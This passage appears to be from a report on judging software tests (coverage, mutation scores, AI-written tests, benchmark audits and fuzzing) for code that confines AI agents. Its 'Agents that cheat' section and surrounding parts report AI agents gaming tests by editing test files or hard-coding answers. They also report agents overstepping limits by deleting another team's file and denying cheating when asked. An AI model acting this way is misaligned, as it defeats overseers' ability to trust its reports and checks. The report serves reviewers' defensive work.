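All three suites have 100% coverage, but their mutation scores range from 0% to 100%. The mutant that survived two tests also shows that nobody had tried a neighbouring folder.

Even so, the suite that scores 100% misses the defect. `may_write` lacks a step to work out where `..` leads, and a tool that only alters existing lines can't check for a missing step. A different choice of test would also have exposed a second defect. If the programmer had used `/work/agent2/notes.txt` as the neighbouring folder, the test would have failed on the original function, because that path also starts with `/work/agent`.

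Mutants that behave like the original program are called equivalent mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference, because the counter always reaches 10 before any larger number. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to inspect the mutants that no test detects, which is slow and error-prone.

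Equivalent mutants can shift the score considerably. Suppose a tool makes 200 mutants, a suite kills 120, and 40 of the 80 survivors are equivalent. Excluding the equivalent mutants gives a score of 120/160, or 75%, but a team that doesn't check for them will report 120/200, or 60%. Teams also differ on whether to count mutants on lines that the tests never run. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), the same tests score 26.09% if those mutants count and 41.38% if they don't. A reviewer can't compare two mutation scores without knowing which mutants each team counted.

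The other drawback is computing time. Inozemtseva and Holmes used a tool to generate 30,779 mutants of Closure Compiler, a program that optimises JavaScript. Running each of its 7,947 tests on every mutant would take about 245 million test runs. Tools avoid much of this work by running only the tests that reach the changed line. Google also leaves out lines it calls "arid", where a mutant would be of little use to developers. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) notes that Google excludes these lines openly and does not count them as successes.

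### Coverage when the number of tests is fixed

A large suite runs more code than a small one and usually catches more defects, so coverage and detection would rise together even if coverage had no effect of its own. To separate the effect of coverage from that of size, Inozemtseva and Holmes randomly selected developer-written tests from five open-source Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code. For each program they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. There were 31,000 suites in total. They measured the coverage of each suite and used mutants as stand-ins for real defects.

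Each suite got two scores. The overall score is the share of all killable mutants in the program that the suite killed. The score on covered code is the same share, but counts only mutants on lines the suite ran, so it measures how well the tests check the code they reach.

To compare coverage with these scores they used a correlation called Kendall's τ (tau). It considers every pair of suites and takes the share of pairs in which the suite with more coverage did better, minus the share in which it did worse. A value of 0.8 means that the suite with more coverage did better in 90% of pairs. A value of 0 means that coverage is no guide. These are the correlations for statement coverage before any adjustment for size:

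| Program | Tests written by developers | Coverage of the full suite | τ with overall score | τ with score on covered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 67% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 7,947 | 76% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 27% | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 54% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 91% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Most of these are high. The exception is the database HSQLDB, where suites with more coverage killed a smaller share of the mutants they reached. Those suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but checked little of it.

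Inozemtseva and Holmes then compared only suites with the same number of tests, and the correlations always fell. They were generally moderate with the overall score and low with the score on covered code. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation dropped from between 0.80 and 0.85 to essentially zero. The correlation remained strongest for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office documents. There, the correlation with the overall score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still informative.

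Stricter kinds of coverage did no better. Decision coverage counts branches, and modified condition coverage requires a test for every combination of conditions within a decision. Both ranked the suites almost exactly as statement coverage did.

Two features of the design limit the result. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated any mutant that the full suite missed as equivalent, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants, though other tests could probably have caught some of them. Their random suites also seldom reached very high coverage, where several earlier studies had seen detection improve most. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Chekam and colleagues later found that detection rose significantly only once coverage was high. Inozemtseva and Holmes argue that a relationship that appears only above 90% coverage would be of little use to most developers, who rarely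 reach that level.

### Judging one suite or comparing many

A reviewer usually has one suite to judge, not a thousand random selections from it. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) studied that situation in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They measured the coverage and mutation score of the existing test suites in Java projects from GitHub, then looked for a pattern across projects.

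In a study of 232 projects, mutation score correlated closely with statement coverage (Kendall's τ = 0.82). The mutation score was on average about 0.87 times the coverage, so a suite with 60% coverage would kill roughly 52% of the mutants. Project size and complexity added no significant information beyond coverage. The correlation was weaker for automatically generated suites (τ = 0.54).

Gopinath and colleagues also report an R² of 0.94, which overstates the fit. It would normally mean that coverage explains 94% of the variation in mutation scores, but they forced their line through zero. For such a line, the standard formula compares the predictions with a guess of zero for every project instead of with the average score. The τ of 0.82 is a safer guide. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% coverage, τ fell to 0.46 while R² rose slightly, so coverage separates poorly tested projects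 from well-tested ones better than it ranks the well-tested ones.

Both 2014 studies used mutants in place of real defects, which probably makes coverage look like a better measure of a test suite than it is. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) explains that tools spread mutants evenly through a program and a test must run a line to kill a mutant there, so the number of lines covered largely determines how many mutants a suite can kill. Real defects may be spread quite differently.

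Chen and colleagues object to holding the number of tests constant at all. Developers do not aim to write exactly 100 tests. They may add tests to cover more code. The suite is then larger because they pursued coverage, and holding its size constant removes part of the benefit that coverage brought.

Chen and colleagues also make a statistical objection. If researchers draw random suites of one size and nearly all of them detect a particular defect, the results hardly vary, so even an excellent measure will show a low correlation with detection. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests for Closure Compiler detect one particular defect, so a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. The correlation can then be no higher than about 0.56. For 15% of the 231 defects they examined, the maximum possible correlation at that suite size was below 0.1.

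This argument is weaker against Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed rather than whether the tests detected one defect. It matters more for research on mutation scores and real defects.

Chen and colleagues proposed a different comparison and tried it on the 231 defects, all real ones that developers had found and fixed. They built some suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new. They built others the same way, but kept a test only if it killed a new mutant. Both kinds of suite did better than random suites of the same size. Until no remaining test could add coverage, choosing by coverage did at least as well as choosing by mutants. After that, only mutants gave a basis for choosing among the remaining tests, and the best results came from using coverage first and then mutants.

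They also shrank test suites that had detected a defect. Most of the smaller suites that kept their mutation score still detected it, but those that kept only their coverage often did not.

Chen and colleagues show that coverage is useful when developers use it to decide what to test next, but this does not make it a good way to rank finished suites. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that when two suites for the same program are about the same size, a few points more coverage is weak evidence that one is better. The pattern that Gopinath and colleagues found across projects is most useful for rough screening, such as identifying a component whose tests are plainly inadequate.

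Coverage can also be a sign of a better testing method. Groce and colleagues used two versions of a random test generator to produce suites for SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine, allowing 30 minutes for each suite. Across all the suites, branch coverage correlated with the number of real defects found, at 0.31 to 0.36. Among suites from the same version of the generator, the correlation mostly disappeared. The better version's suites had more coverage and found more defects, while the differences between suites from the same version were largely due to chance.

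### Coverage and the defects that users report

The most direct evidence comes from defects found after release. Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong (2009) studied two products, Microsoft's Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. In both, higher coverage was associated with fewer problems reported from the field, after they adjusted for the number of changes to the code before release.

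The unadjusted correlations from the same research, reported in *Code coverage and postrelease defects* (Kochhar, Lo and colleagues, 2017), show why the adjustment matters. The correlation between coverage and defects was slightly negative for Avaya, as one would hope, but positive for Microsoft, where code with more coverage had more defects. A likely reason is that developers test most heavily the code that changes most, and frequent changes also introduce more defects.

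Kochhar and colleagues did a much broader study, of 100 open-source Java projects. For each project they chose a stable release at least six months old, ran its tests to measure coverage, and counted the bugs that users and developers had reported against that release. The correlation between coverage and the number of bugs was −0.06, which is not significantly different from zero. The correlation with bugs per line of code was 0.16, which was also not significant and would mean that projects with higher coverage had more bugs per line. For individual files, the correlation with bugs per line was −0.02. This was statistically significant because there were tens of thousands of files, but it is far too small to be useful.

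They did find a moderate correlation (−0.36) in one calculation, between a project's number of bugs and its coverage divided by its complexity. This may mainly reflect size, because large projects are complex and have more bugs whatever their coverage. The correlation disappeared when they counted bugs per line of code.

Coverage may still have an effect despite these results. A program with more users tends to get more bug reports and may also attract more tests, which could hide a benefit. Also, only eight of the 100 projects had coverage above 75%, so the study provides little evidence about the levels that a developer of safety-critical software would report.

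Comparing parts of a single product avoids some of these problems. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) did this for SAP HANA, a large commercial database that SAP had been developing for more than ten years. In 70 of 72 time segments, the covered code had fewer bugs than it would have had if bugs were spread evenly through the code. This is consistent evidence in favour of coverage, but it does not prove that the tests prevented the bugs, since the code that developers chose to test may have been better written to begin with. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) likewise criticises earlier research in general for mainly looking for correlations without establishing a cause.

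### Mutation scores and real defects

Mutation scores can replace coverage only if tests that kill mutants also tend to catch real defects. In 2014 René Just and colleagues examined 357 real defects from five Java programs. For each defect, they compared the developers' tests from before the fix with the improved tests from after it, which could detect the defect. If the improved tests also killed mutants that the old ones had missed, they counted the defect as coupled to those mutants. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* reports that 73% of the defects were coupled to common kinds of mutant and 17% were coupled to no mutant at all. A suite could therefore have a perfect mutation score and still miss a sizeable minority of real defects, as happened with `may_write`.

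Just and colleagues also ran automatically generated test suites. According to Chen and colleagues, the correlation between killing mutants and detecting the real defect was moderate to strong. It was higher than the correlation for statement coverage and remained significant when coverage was held fixed.

Groce and colleagues thought the study was a good start but not enough. It mainly showed that tests which catch more defects also kill more mutants. A reviewer who has only a mutation score needs evidence of the reverse, that tests which kill more mutants also catch more defects.

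Mike Papadakis and colleagues looked for that in 2018, using 231 of the Java defects as well as defects in four C programs. For each Java defect, they pooled the developers' tests with tests from two generators, then drew 10,000 random suites from the pool at each of 20 sizes. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it detected the defect was moderate to strong when they ignored suite size, but negligible to weak when they held size fixed. They concluded that size explained most of the relationship.

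The statistical objection from Chen and colleagues is strongest here. At 11 of the 20 suite sizes, for most defects, either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of suites were likely to detect the defect, so a high correlation was impossible. For one defect that only a single test in the pool could detect, they found a correlation of 0.39 when suite sizes varied and between 0.57 and 0.70 when they were fixed. If size explained the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for this defect too.

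*Identifying and Replicating Code Patterns Driving Performance Regressions in Software Systems* (2025) reports that Papadakis and colleagues also found that suites with higher mutation scores were significantly better at detecting faults, even though the correlation was weak. Writing a test for each surviving mutant will probably help a developer catch more defects, but a reviewer can't reliably use the score to predict whether a suite will catch a particular defect.

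In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis and colleagues with more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. Unlike the earlier studies, they found that the number of tests had little to do with either mutation scores or real bugs detected. Coverage and mutation scores helped to compare models when the models worked from correct code. Among suites from a single model, the correlation between coverage and bugs detected was usually below 0.2, much as in the SpiderMonkey data. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites had close to 100% coverage, and the correlation between coverage and mutation score was only 0.11.

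### What a low, high or rising figure supports

A low coverage figure is the easiest to interpret, because tests cannot detect a defect in code they never run. Groce and colleagues give the example of a 2014 bug in Apple's software for secure connections, in which a duplicated `goto fail` line made the program skip the step that verified a server's signature. No test could have run that step, so a coverage report would have marked it as unexecuted. They add that developers might have ignored the warning, because this kind of code is difficult to test.

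The coverage percentage matters less here than where the gaps are. A tool for containing AI agents might have 60% coverage because nobody tested the code that formats its reports, or because nobody tested the code that refuses permission. A reviewer should ask for the list of uncovered lines and look first for the ones that enforce a limit. Low coverage does not show that the code has many defects, and developers may have other evidence about the code, such as a formal proof.

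High coverage mainly shows that the developers haven't left large areas untested. It would not have revealed Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The program returned as many bytes as a remote user asked for without checking that the user had sent that many, which let attackers read passwords and private keys from memory. Groce and colleagues point out that tests could run every line and branch around the fault without exposing it. They doubt that mutation testing would have helped either. As in `may_write`, the code lacked a check, and to expose the fault someone had to think of requesting more bytes than they had sent.

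Before relying on a high coverage figure, a reviewer needs to know which code it includes. Gopinath and colleagues found that one coverage tool left out every class that no test had touched, which makes a partly tested program look thoroughly tested. A mutation score for the most important files would then show whether the tests check the behavior of the code they run. If the developer has no such score, the reviewer can ask for a small version of the same experiment, in which the developer breaks ten of the lines that enforce limits, one at a time, and counts how many of the changes make a test fail.

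A rising figure is harder to interpret, because there are several ways to produce one. Take a program with 1,000 lines, of which the tests cover 700. The team could raise coverage from 70% to 80% in any of these ways:

- write tests with assertions for another 100 lines
- call those 100 lines without checking the results
- exclude 125 untested lines from the report, since 700 is 80% of 875

Only the tests with assertions do much to improve detection. Excluding the 125 lines may be reasonable if they are dead code, but it adds no evidence about the remaining code. A mutation score computed over all the original code would rise noticeably only if the team had written the assertions. The HSQLDB suites show that something similar can happen even when nobody intends to mislead, since a broad test that checks little raises coverage but lowers the share of reached mutants that the suite kills.

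### When coverage becomes a target

Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find untested code and advise against making a fixed percentage the goal. They suggest that the coverage requirement in DO-178B, an American aviation standard, may increase costs without necessarily improving quality. The standard required tests of the most critical software to meet a strict form of coverage close to modified condition coverage. By contrast, *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* concludes that enforcing high coverage could reduce defects at SAP. Neither study compared teams that had a target with teams that did not, so both conclusions are extrapolations.

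Setting a coverage target probably makes coverage a weaker measure. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew their suites at random from existing tests, so nobody had written those suites to reach a particular percentage. A team that has to reach 90% by a deadline will naturally start with code that is easy to run, and can leave out assertions without affecting the number. The last few points also take the most effort, because testing effort rises exponentially with coverage, as Mockus and colleagues found. The code still uncovered at that stage often deals with rare errors and misuse, and may be the code that matters most in a tool that contains an AI agent.

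Mutation scores are harder to inflate this way, because a test without assertions kills almost no mutants, but a team can still inflate them. Suppose someone writes a test for `may_write` by recording whatever the function currently returns. The function returns True for `/work/agent/../../etc/passwd`, so the test asserts True. The test passes, and it kills three of the five mutants in the table. It also encodes the defect as correct behaviour, so it will fail when somebody repairs the function.

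A requirement is harder to game if it applies to specific lines of code rather than setting a percentage for the whole program. For code that enforces a limit on an AI system, a reviewer could require the developer to explain every uncovered line, show that disabling any one check makes the tests fail, and have a second person confirm that the expected answers come from the specification, not from the program's current output.

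## What a test count means when AI writes the tests

To write a test by hand, a programmer has to choose an input and work out the right answer, and often notices a mistake in the code along the way. At ten minutes a test, a suite of 300 means somebody spent about 50 hours examining the program. A large suite therefore suggested that a team had taken testing seriously, even though its size was never a good measure of how many defects it would catch.

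Coding agents have removed most of the effort of writing tests. For *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) took the human-written tests out of 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. The agents averaged roughly 900 to 1,400 tests an hour. A developer who runs several at once can add thousands of tests in an hour without reading any of them.

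### Coverage, mutation scores and empty tests

The agents' tests were better than the human-written ones by the usual measures. The table gives averages per project. Its last column is the share of tests that still passed after the researchers replaced every function body with a stub that does nothing.

| Author | Tests | Time to write | Line coverage | Mutation score | Pass on stubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
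| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 299 | 20 min | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 162 | 10 min | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 47 | 2 min | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| Human developers | 263 | – | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

Claude Code wrote six times as many tests as Codex, but its mutation score was only nine points higher. The human average of 263 tests is also misleading because most of those tests come from the Python projects, which averaged 679, compared with 49 in C++ and 60 in Rust. According to Pasternak and colleagues, Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the human developers. Human tests covered an average of 8.5 lines of code each, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code's.

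About a tenth of the tests passed on stubs, whether people or agents wrote them. In a 50-test suite that is five tests, which a reviewer could find by reading, but in a 5,000-test suite it is 500.

The agents' lead was also smaller on larger projects. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's suites were about as good as the human ones. Pasternak and colleagues add that companies often have more mature suites than these open-source projects, which would narrow the lead further.

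Agents seem to test less thoroughly when testing is only part of the job. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 code changes agents submitted to real projects. In the Python projects, existing tests ran only 27% of the lines the agents changed. When agents submitted tests with their code, those tests raised coverage in only 22.5% of cases for Python and 35.9% for Java. Human developers may do no better. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026), a study of 2,232 commits, found that tests written by agents and by people brought similar gains in coverage.

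Some evidence on real bugs is more favourable. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 historical Python bugs, while the projects' human-written tests caught five. The comparison is uneven, though, because the study was about writing tests when a bug is fixed, and the human tests were general ones not written for these bugs.

### Using mutants to choose the tests

A test count is more informative if every test must be shown to be useful before it is included. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Meta built on this principle.

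1. Engineers supply a description of a concern, such as a privacy bug that the company has had before.
2. A language model inserts a similar bug into a piece of existing code.
3. If the existing tests fail, they already protect against the bug, and the system drops it. If they pass, a second prompt asks a model whether the change makes any difference to what the code does.
4. For each bug that does make a difference, the model writes a test that should pass on the original code and fail on the altered code. The system runs the test on both to check.
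5. An engineer decides whether to accept the test.

The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes (units of code), or about one for every 19 classes. Each caught an inserted bug that no existing test could catch. Meta would have thrown away 277 of them if it had kept only tests that raised line coverage. In trials at Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) used similar feedback on two sets of small programming problems and reached mutation scores of about 89%.

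Meta's 571 tests are therefore better evidence than several thousand unfiltered ones would be, but only about future mistakes. The prompt describes the original code as correct, and the system rejects any test that fails on that code. If the original code already contains a privacy bug, a test that exposes it will be rejected before an engineer sees it.

### Errors shared by code and tests

When one model writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a safety rule: "Halt the agent once it has had three commands refused." The agent takes this to mean more than three, and writes:

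```
def must_halt(refusals):
    return refusals > 3
```

It then writes the tests:

```
assert must_halt(2) == False
assert must_halt(3) == False
assert must_halt(4) == True
```

All three tests pass with 100% coverage, but the function is wrong, because it lets the agent continue after a third refusal. The tests check the values on either side of the limit, as a careful tester would. They also kill the obvious mutants, since changing `>` to `>=`, or 3 to 2 or 4, makes at least one test fail. The agent could add a thousand more tests, one for every number from 5 to 1,004, and they would all pass. A person working from the original sentence would write a test that expects True for three refusals, and that test would fail.

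If somebody later corrects the function, an agent told to make all the tests pass might put the error back to satisfy the second test.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions that five language models had written for standard programming tasks. They kept only faults that were fairly hard to find, meaning that at least half of the reference tests had missed them. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of these faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

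Writing the tests first helps, but it still left three-quarters of these faults undetected. One likely reason is that a model that misreads a task once may misread it again. The study mostly used small, inexpensive models, so the percentages may not hold for the best current systems.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty functions from real Java projects and for the developers' corrected versions. Of the tests written from the faulty code, 3.8% asserted the faulty behaviour as correct and 3.0% caught the bug. For tests written from the corrected code, the figures were 0.5% and 8.5%. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from correct code also tended to be misled most often by faulty code, which suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem.

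The models also caught fewer bugs when they could see the faulty code. On average, a model caught the bug in 45 of the 318 functions when it saw that code, and in 55 when it saw only the function's name, inputs and surrounding code. The best result, 73, came from having a model first describe what the function was meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. Giving it the code along with the description lowered the figure to 52.

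Ordinary quality measures do not reveal the problem. In a separate study of coverage and mutation scores, Zhao and colleagues found that coverage of faulty code was only weakly related to whether the tests caught the fault. Mutation testing did not apply, because it requires a suite that passes to begin with, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails.

Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests, and found that it kept a flawed oracle in 75 of them (11.1%). Some of these tests preserved behaviour that the agent had identified as wrong, and others had assertions too weak to check the intended property. In more than half of the 675 runs, there was no sign that Codex had measured coverage, which would have shown what its passing tests had missed.

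### Passing patches in coding benchmarks

The same weakness affects the benchmarks that AI developers use to show how well their models write code. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project, and the model writes a change to the code (a patch). The patch counts as a success if it passes the project's own tests. The project's developers wrote these tests and the model does not see them, so shared errors and cheating should be less of a concern than usual.

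Even so, many patches that pass are wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that human reviewers had screened. For each patch, an automated auditor tried to write a new test that the project's official fix would pass and the model's patch would fail. It succeeded for 26.8% of them. The true share that differ from the official fix could be higher, because the auditor may have missed some. But a patch that differs can still be a reasonable solution, especially where the problem report was vague.

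*SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes such failures to tests that never run the code affected by the patch and tests that run it but accept an answer that is only superficially right. More coverage would help with the first problem, but the second requires tests designed to reject plausible but wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* generates these tests in much the same way as Meta's system does.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found that 36.4% of the passing patches that were certainly incorrect went wrong because the model had made additional changes to the program's behaviour. Tests for the reported problem may not cover those changes. A project maintainer reviewing the patch would probably check them, and would also consider whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. A benchmark pass rate is therefore not an estimate of how many patches maintainers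 would accept.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also make tests pass without solving the task. It might write code that returns the right answers only for the test inputs, or it might edit the test files. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks. It scores each model by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

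| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Only the large differences are convincing. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes very different levels of reliability. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, so the runs are not all independent.

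Gray Swan's percentages also include kinds of cheating other than falsifying test results, such as crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The rate of cheating also depends on the instructions and on what other agents are doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating can therefore spread among agents that share their work, so their reports of success are not independent confirmations.

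Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked. When an agent writes "all 2,000 tests pass", it may have weakened the tests, or the statement may be false. A reviewer should check it, even if the agent is at the top of Gray Swan's table.

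### Checks for a reviewer

The reviewer should first find out who wrote the tests and what they worked from. If the same model wrote the code and the tests, someone else needs to supply the expected answers for the most important rules from the specification, without looking at the code. A second model may help less than it seems. When Pasternak and colleagues had the three agents, which came from different companies, translate existing tests from C++ to Rust, the resulting suites had similar strengths and weaknesses on most projects.

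Next, the reviewer should establish whether the coding agent could see or change the tests. The project's version history will usually show whether the tests or the code came first and whether the agent edited any test files. Someone other than the agent should then rerun the original tests on a clean copy of the code. Hidden tests are useful, but they don't replace reading what the agent did. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. Hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

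The reviewer still has to check whether the tests fail on broken code. Replacing every function with a stub quickly finds the tests that check nothing, and the reviewer can subtract those from the count. Putting back bugs that the developers fixed is a harder and more realistic check. But the three tests for `must_halt` would do well on both stubs and mutants, so a reviewer who skipped the specification would still approve a function that halts the agent one refusal too late.

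## Judging fuzzing by targets, hours and coverage

The tests for `must_halt` all passed because one author had chosen both the inputs and the expected answers. A fuzzer generates its own inputs, so nobody has to think of the awkward case in advance. But somebody still has to connect the fuzzer to the right piece of code and decide which results are wrong. Developers usually summarise their fuzzing as a number of targets, hours and a coverage percentage, and a reader can't tell from these figures how well either task was done.

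### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

This small program reads a file and crashes if the file starts with the letters FUZZ:

```
def parse(data):
    if data[0] == "F":
        if data[1] == "U":
            if data[2] == "Z":
                if data[3] == "Z":
                    crash()
```

A blackbox fuzzer sends random files without tracking what happens inside the program. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file starts with FUZZ about once in 4.3 billion tries. At 1,000 files a second, the crash would take about 50 days to appear on average.

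Most fuzzers in use today are coverage-guided, also called greybox. They work as follows.

1. Start with a few sample files, called the seed corpus.
2. Pick a file from the corpus and change a small part of it at random.
3. Run the program on the changed file and record which branches it executes.
4. If the file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, add it to the corpus.
5. If the oracle reports an error, save the file for the programmers.
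6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose each change replaces one of the first four bytes with a random value, and the fuzzer always works from the newest file in the corpus. A change puts an F in the first position with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. The resulting file reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and needs only one more successful change to get the U. The four steps take about 4,096 files on average, or four seconds.

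Real fuzzers add refinements. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe the two most popular fuzzers of the time. AFL runs a whole program from the command line, while Google's LibFuzzer needs a fuzz target and also tracks how often each branch runs. Both depend on intermediate successes to make progress. If `parse` compared all four letters in a single step, a file starting with FUZ would reach no new code, so the fuzzer would not keep it.

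### What a target reaches and what the oracle notices

A fuzz target determines where the generated inputs go. The programming language PHP has one target that feeds scripts to its parser and another that executes them. A developer who used only the parser target could truthfully report thousands of hours of fuzzing on PHP without running any scripts. At the time of Böhme and Falk's study, Google's OSS-Fuzz had 1,326 fuzzable programs from 176 projects, or about seven and a half per project. That average reveals little about any one project, because a developer can split one target into ten without reaching any more code.

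The choice of oracle matters just as much. For `may_write`, where a crash detector will never find anything wrong, a useful target has to check the answer:

```
def fuzz_may_write(path):
    if may_write(path):
        assert is_inside(path, "/work/agent")
```

Here `is_inside` works out where the path really leads. If the fuzzer starts from `/work/agent/notes.txt` and changes one character at a time, about one change in 21 will replace the slash after `agent`. The new path lies outside the folder but `may_write` still returns True, so the assertion fails almost at once, and a second of fuzzing with it would have achieved more than a month with the crash detector.

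For programs in C and C++, the most important oracle is AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads or writes memory it should not touch. Without it, a program that reads past the end of its data, as OpenSSL did in the Heartbleed case, will often keep running normally. But AddressSanitizer can't detect when a program grants a permission it should have refused. A report on software that confines an AI agent therefore leaves out most of the rules the software is meant to enforce if it mentions only AddressSanitizer.

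Crash counts also need care, because one bug can produce thousands of crashes. The experiment in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers reduced to 235 by hand.

### Estimating the chance of a new discovery

A fuzzer never finishes, so testers need some way to judge how much it still has to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows one from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest catch many individuals of the common species but miss many rare species, and they use statistical methods to estimate what they missed. In Böhme's model, each input is an individual, and the branches it reaches and the bugs it triggers are species.

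The most useful quantity is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input will reach something new. Testers can estimate it with a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed:

discovery probability ≈ branches seen exactly once ÷ inputs run

Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 12 branches were each reached by exactly one of them. The estimate is 12 in a million.

This works because any one of the million inputs, had it come last, would have discovered a new branch only if it reached one that none of the other 999,999 reached. If the 12 branches seen exactly once belong to 12 different inputs, then 12 of the million would have made a discovery. The fuzzer generates the next input the same way, so its chance of discovering a new branch should be about 12 in a million. Branches that the fuzzer has reached thousands of times don't affect the calculation.

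At 1,000 inputs a second, a chance of 1.2 in 100,000 per input means the fuzzer would reach something new about every 83 seconds. So this campaign is far from exhausted, however many hours it has run.

Böhme proposed using such estimates to decide when to stop. A client might require that the chance of finding a vulnerability with the next input be below 1 in 100 million, and the tester could work out how much more fuzzing that would take. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches the method to programmers.

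The Good-Turing estimate is of limited use when a campaign has found no crashes. If the million inputs were independent, the rule of three would limit the chance of a crash to 3 in a million, which is lower than the Good-Turing figure of 12 in a million and has a stated confidence level. The estimate is more useful for measuring progress, because it can show that a fuzzer is still regularly reaching unfamiliar code.

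### Why the estimate applies to one fuzzer, one target and one oracle

Residual risk, in this setting, is the chance that the next input triggers a bug that the fuzzer has not yet found. It can't exceed the discovery probability, because an unseen bug is one of the things still to discover:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability

Both are probabilities for the next input from this particular fuzzer, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random. If a bug is triggered only by a file that the fuzzer would generate once in a trillion tries, the residual risk from that bug is one in a trillion per input, but somebody who has read the code can write the file on purpose.

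The inputs also reach only the code that the target calls. If no target calls the function that refuses permissions, that function contributes nothing to the estimate. Böhme therefore limits the claim to species within the fuzzer's search space.

The oracle imposes a similar limit, because Böhme's guarantee covers only vulnerabilities that the analysis can detect. `may_write` has two branches, and a fuzzer will reach both within a few inputs if its corpus includes an allowed path. After a million inputs, no branch will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a discovery is zero. That estimate is correct if the oracle is a crash detector, since the fuzzer will never find anything, but the function is still broken.

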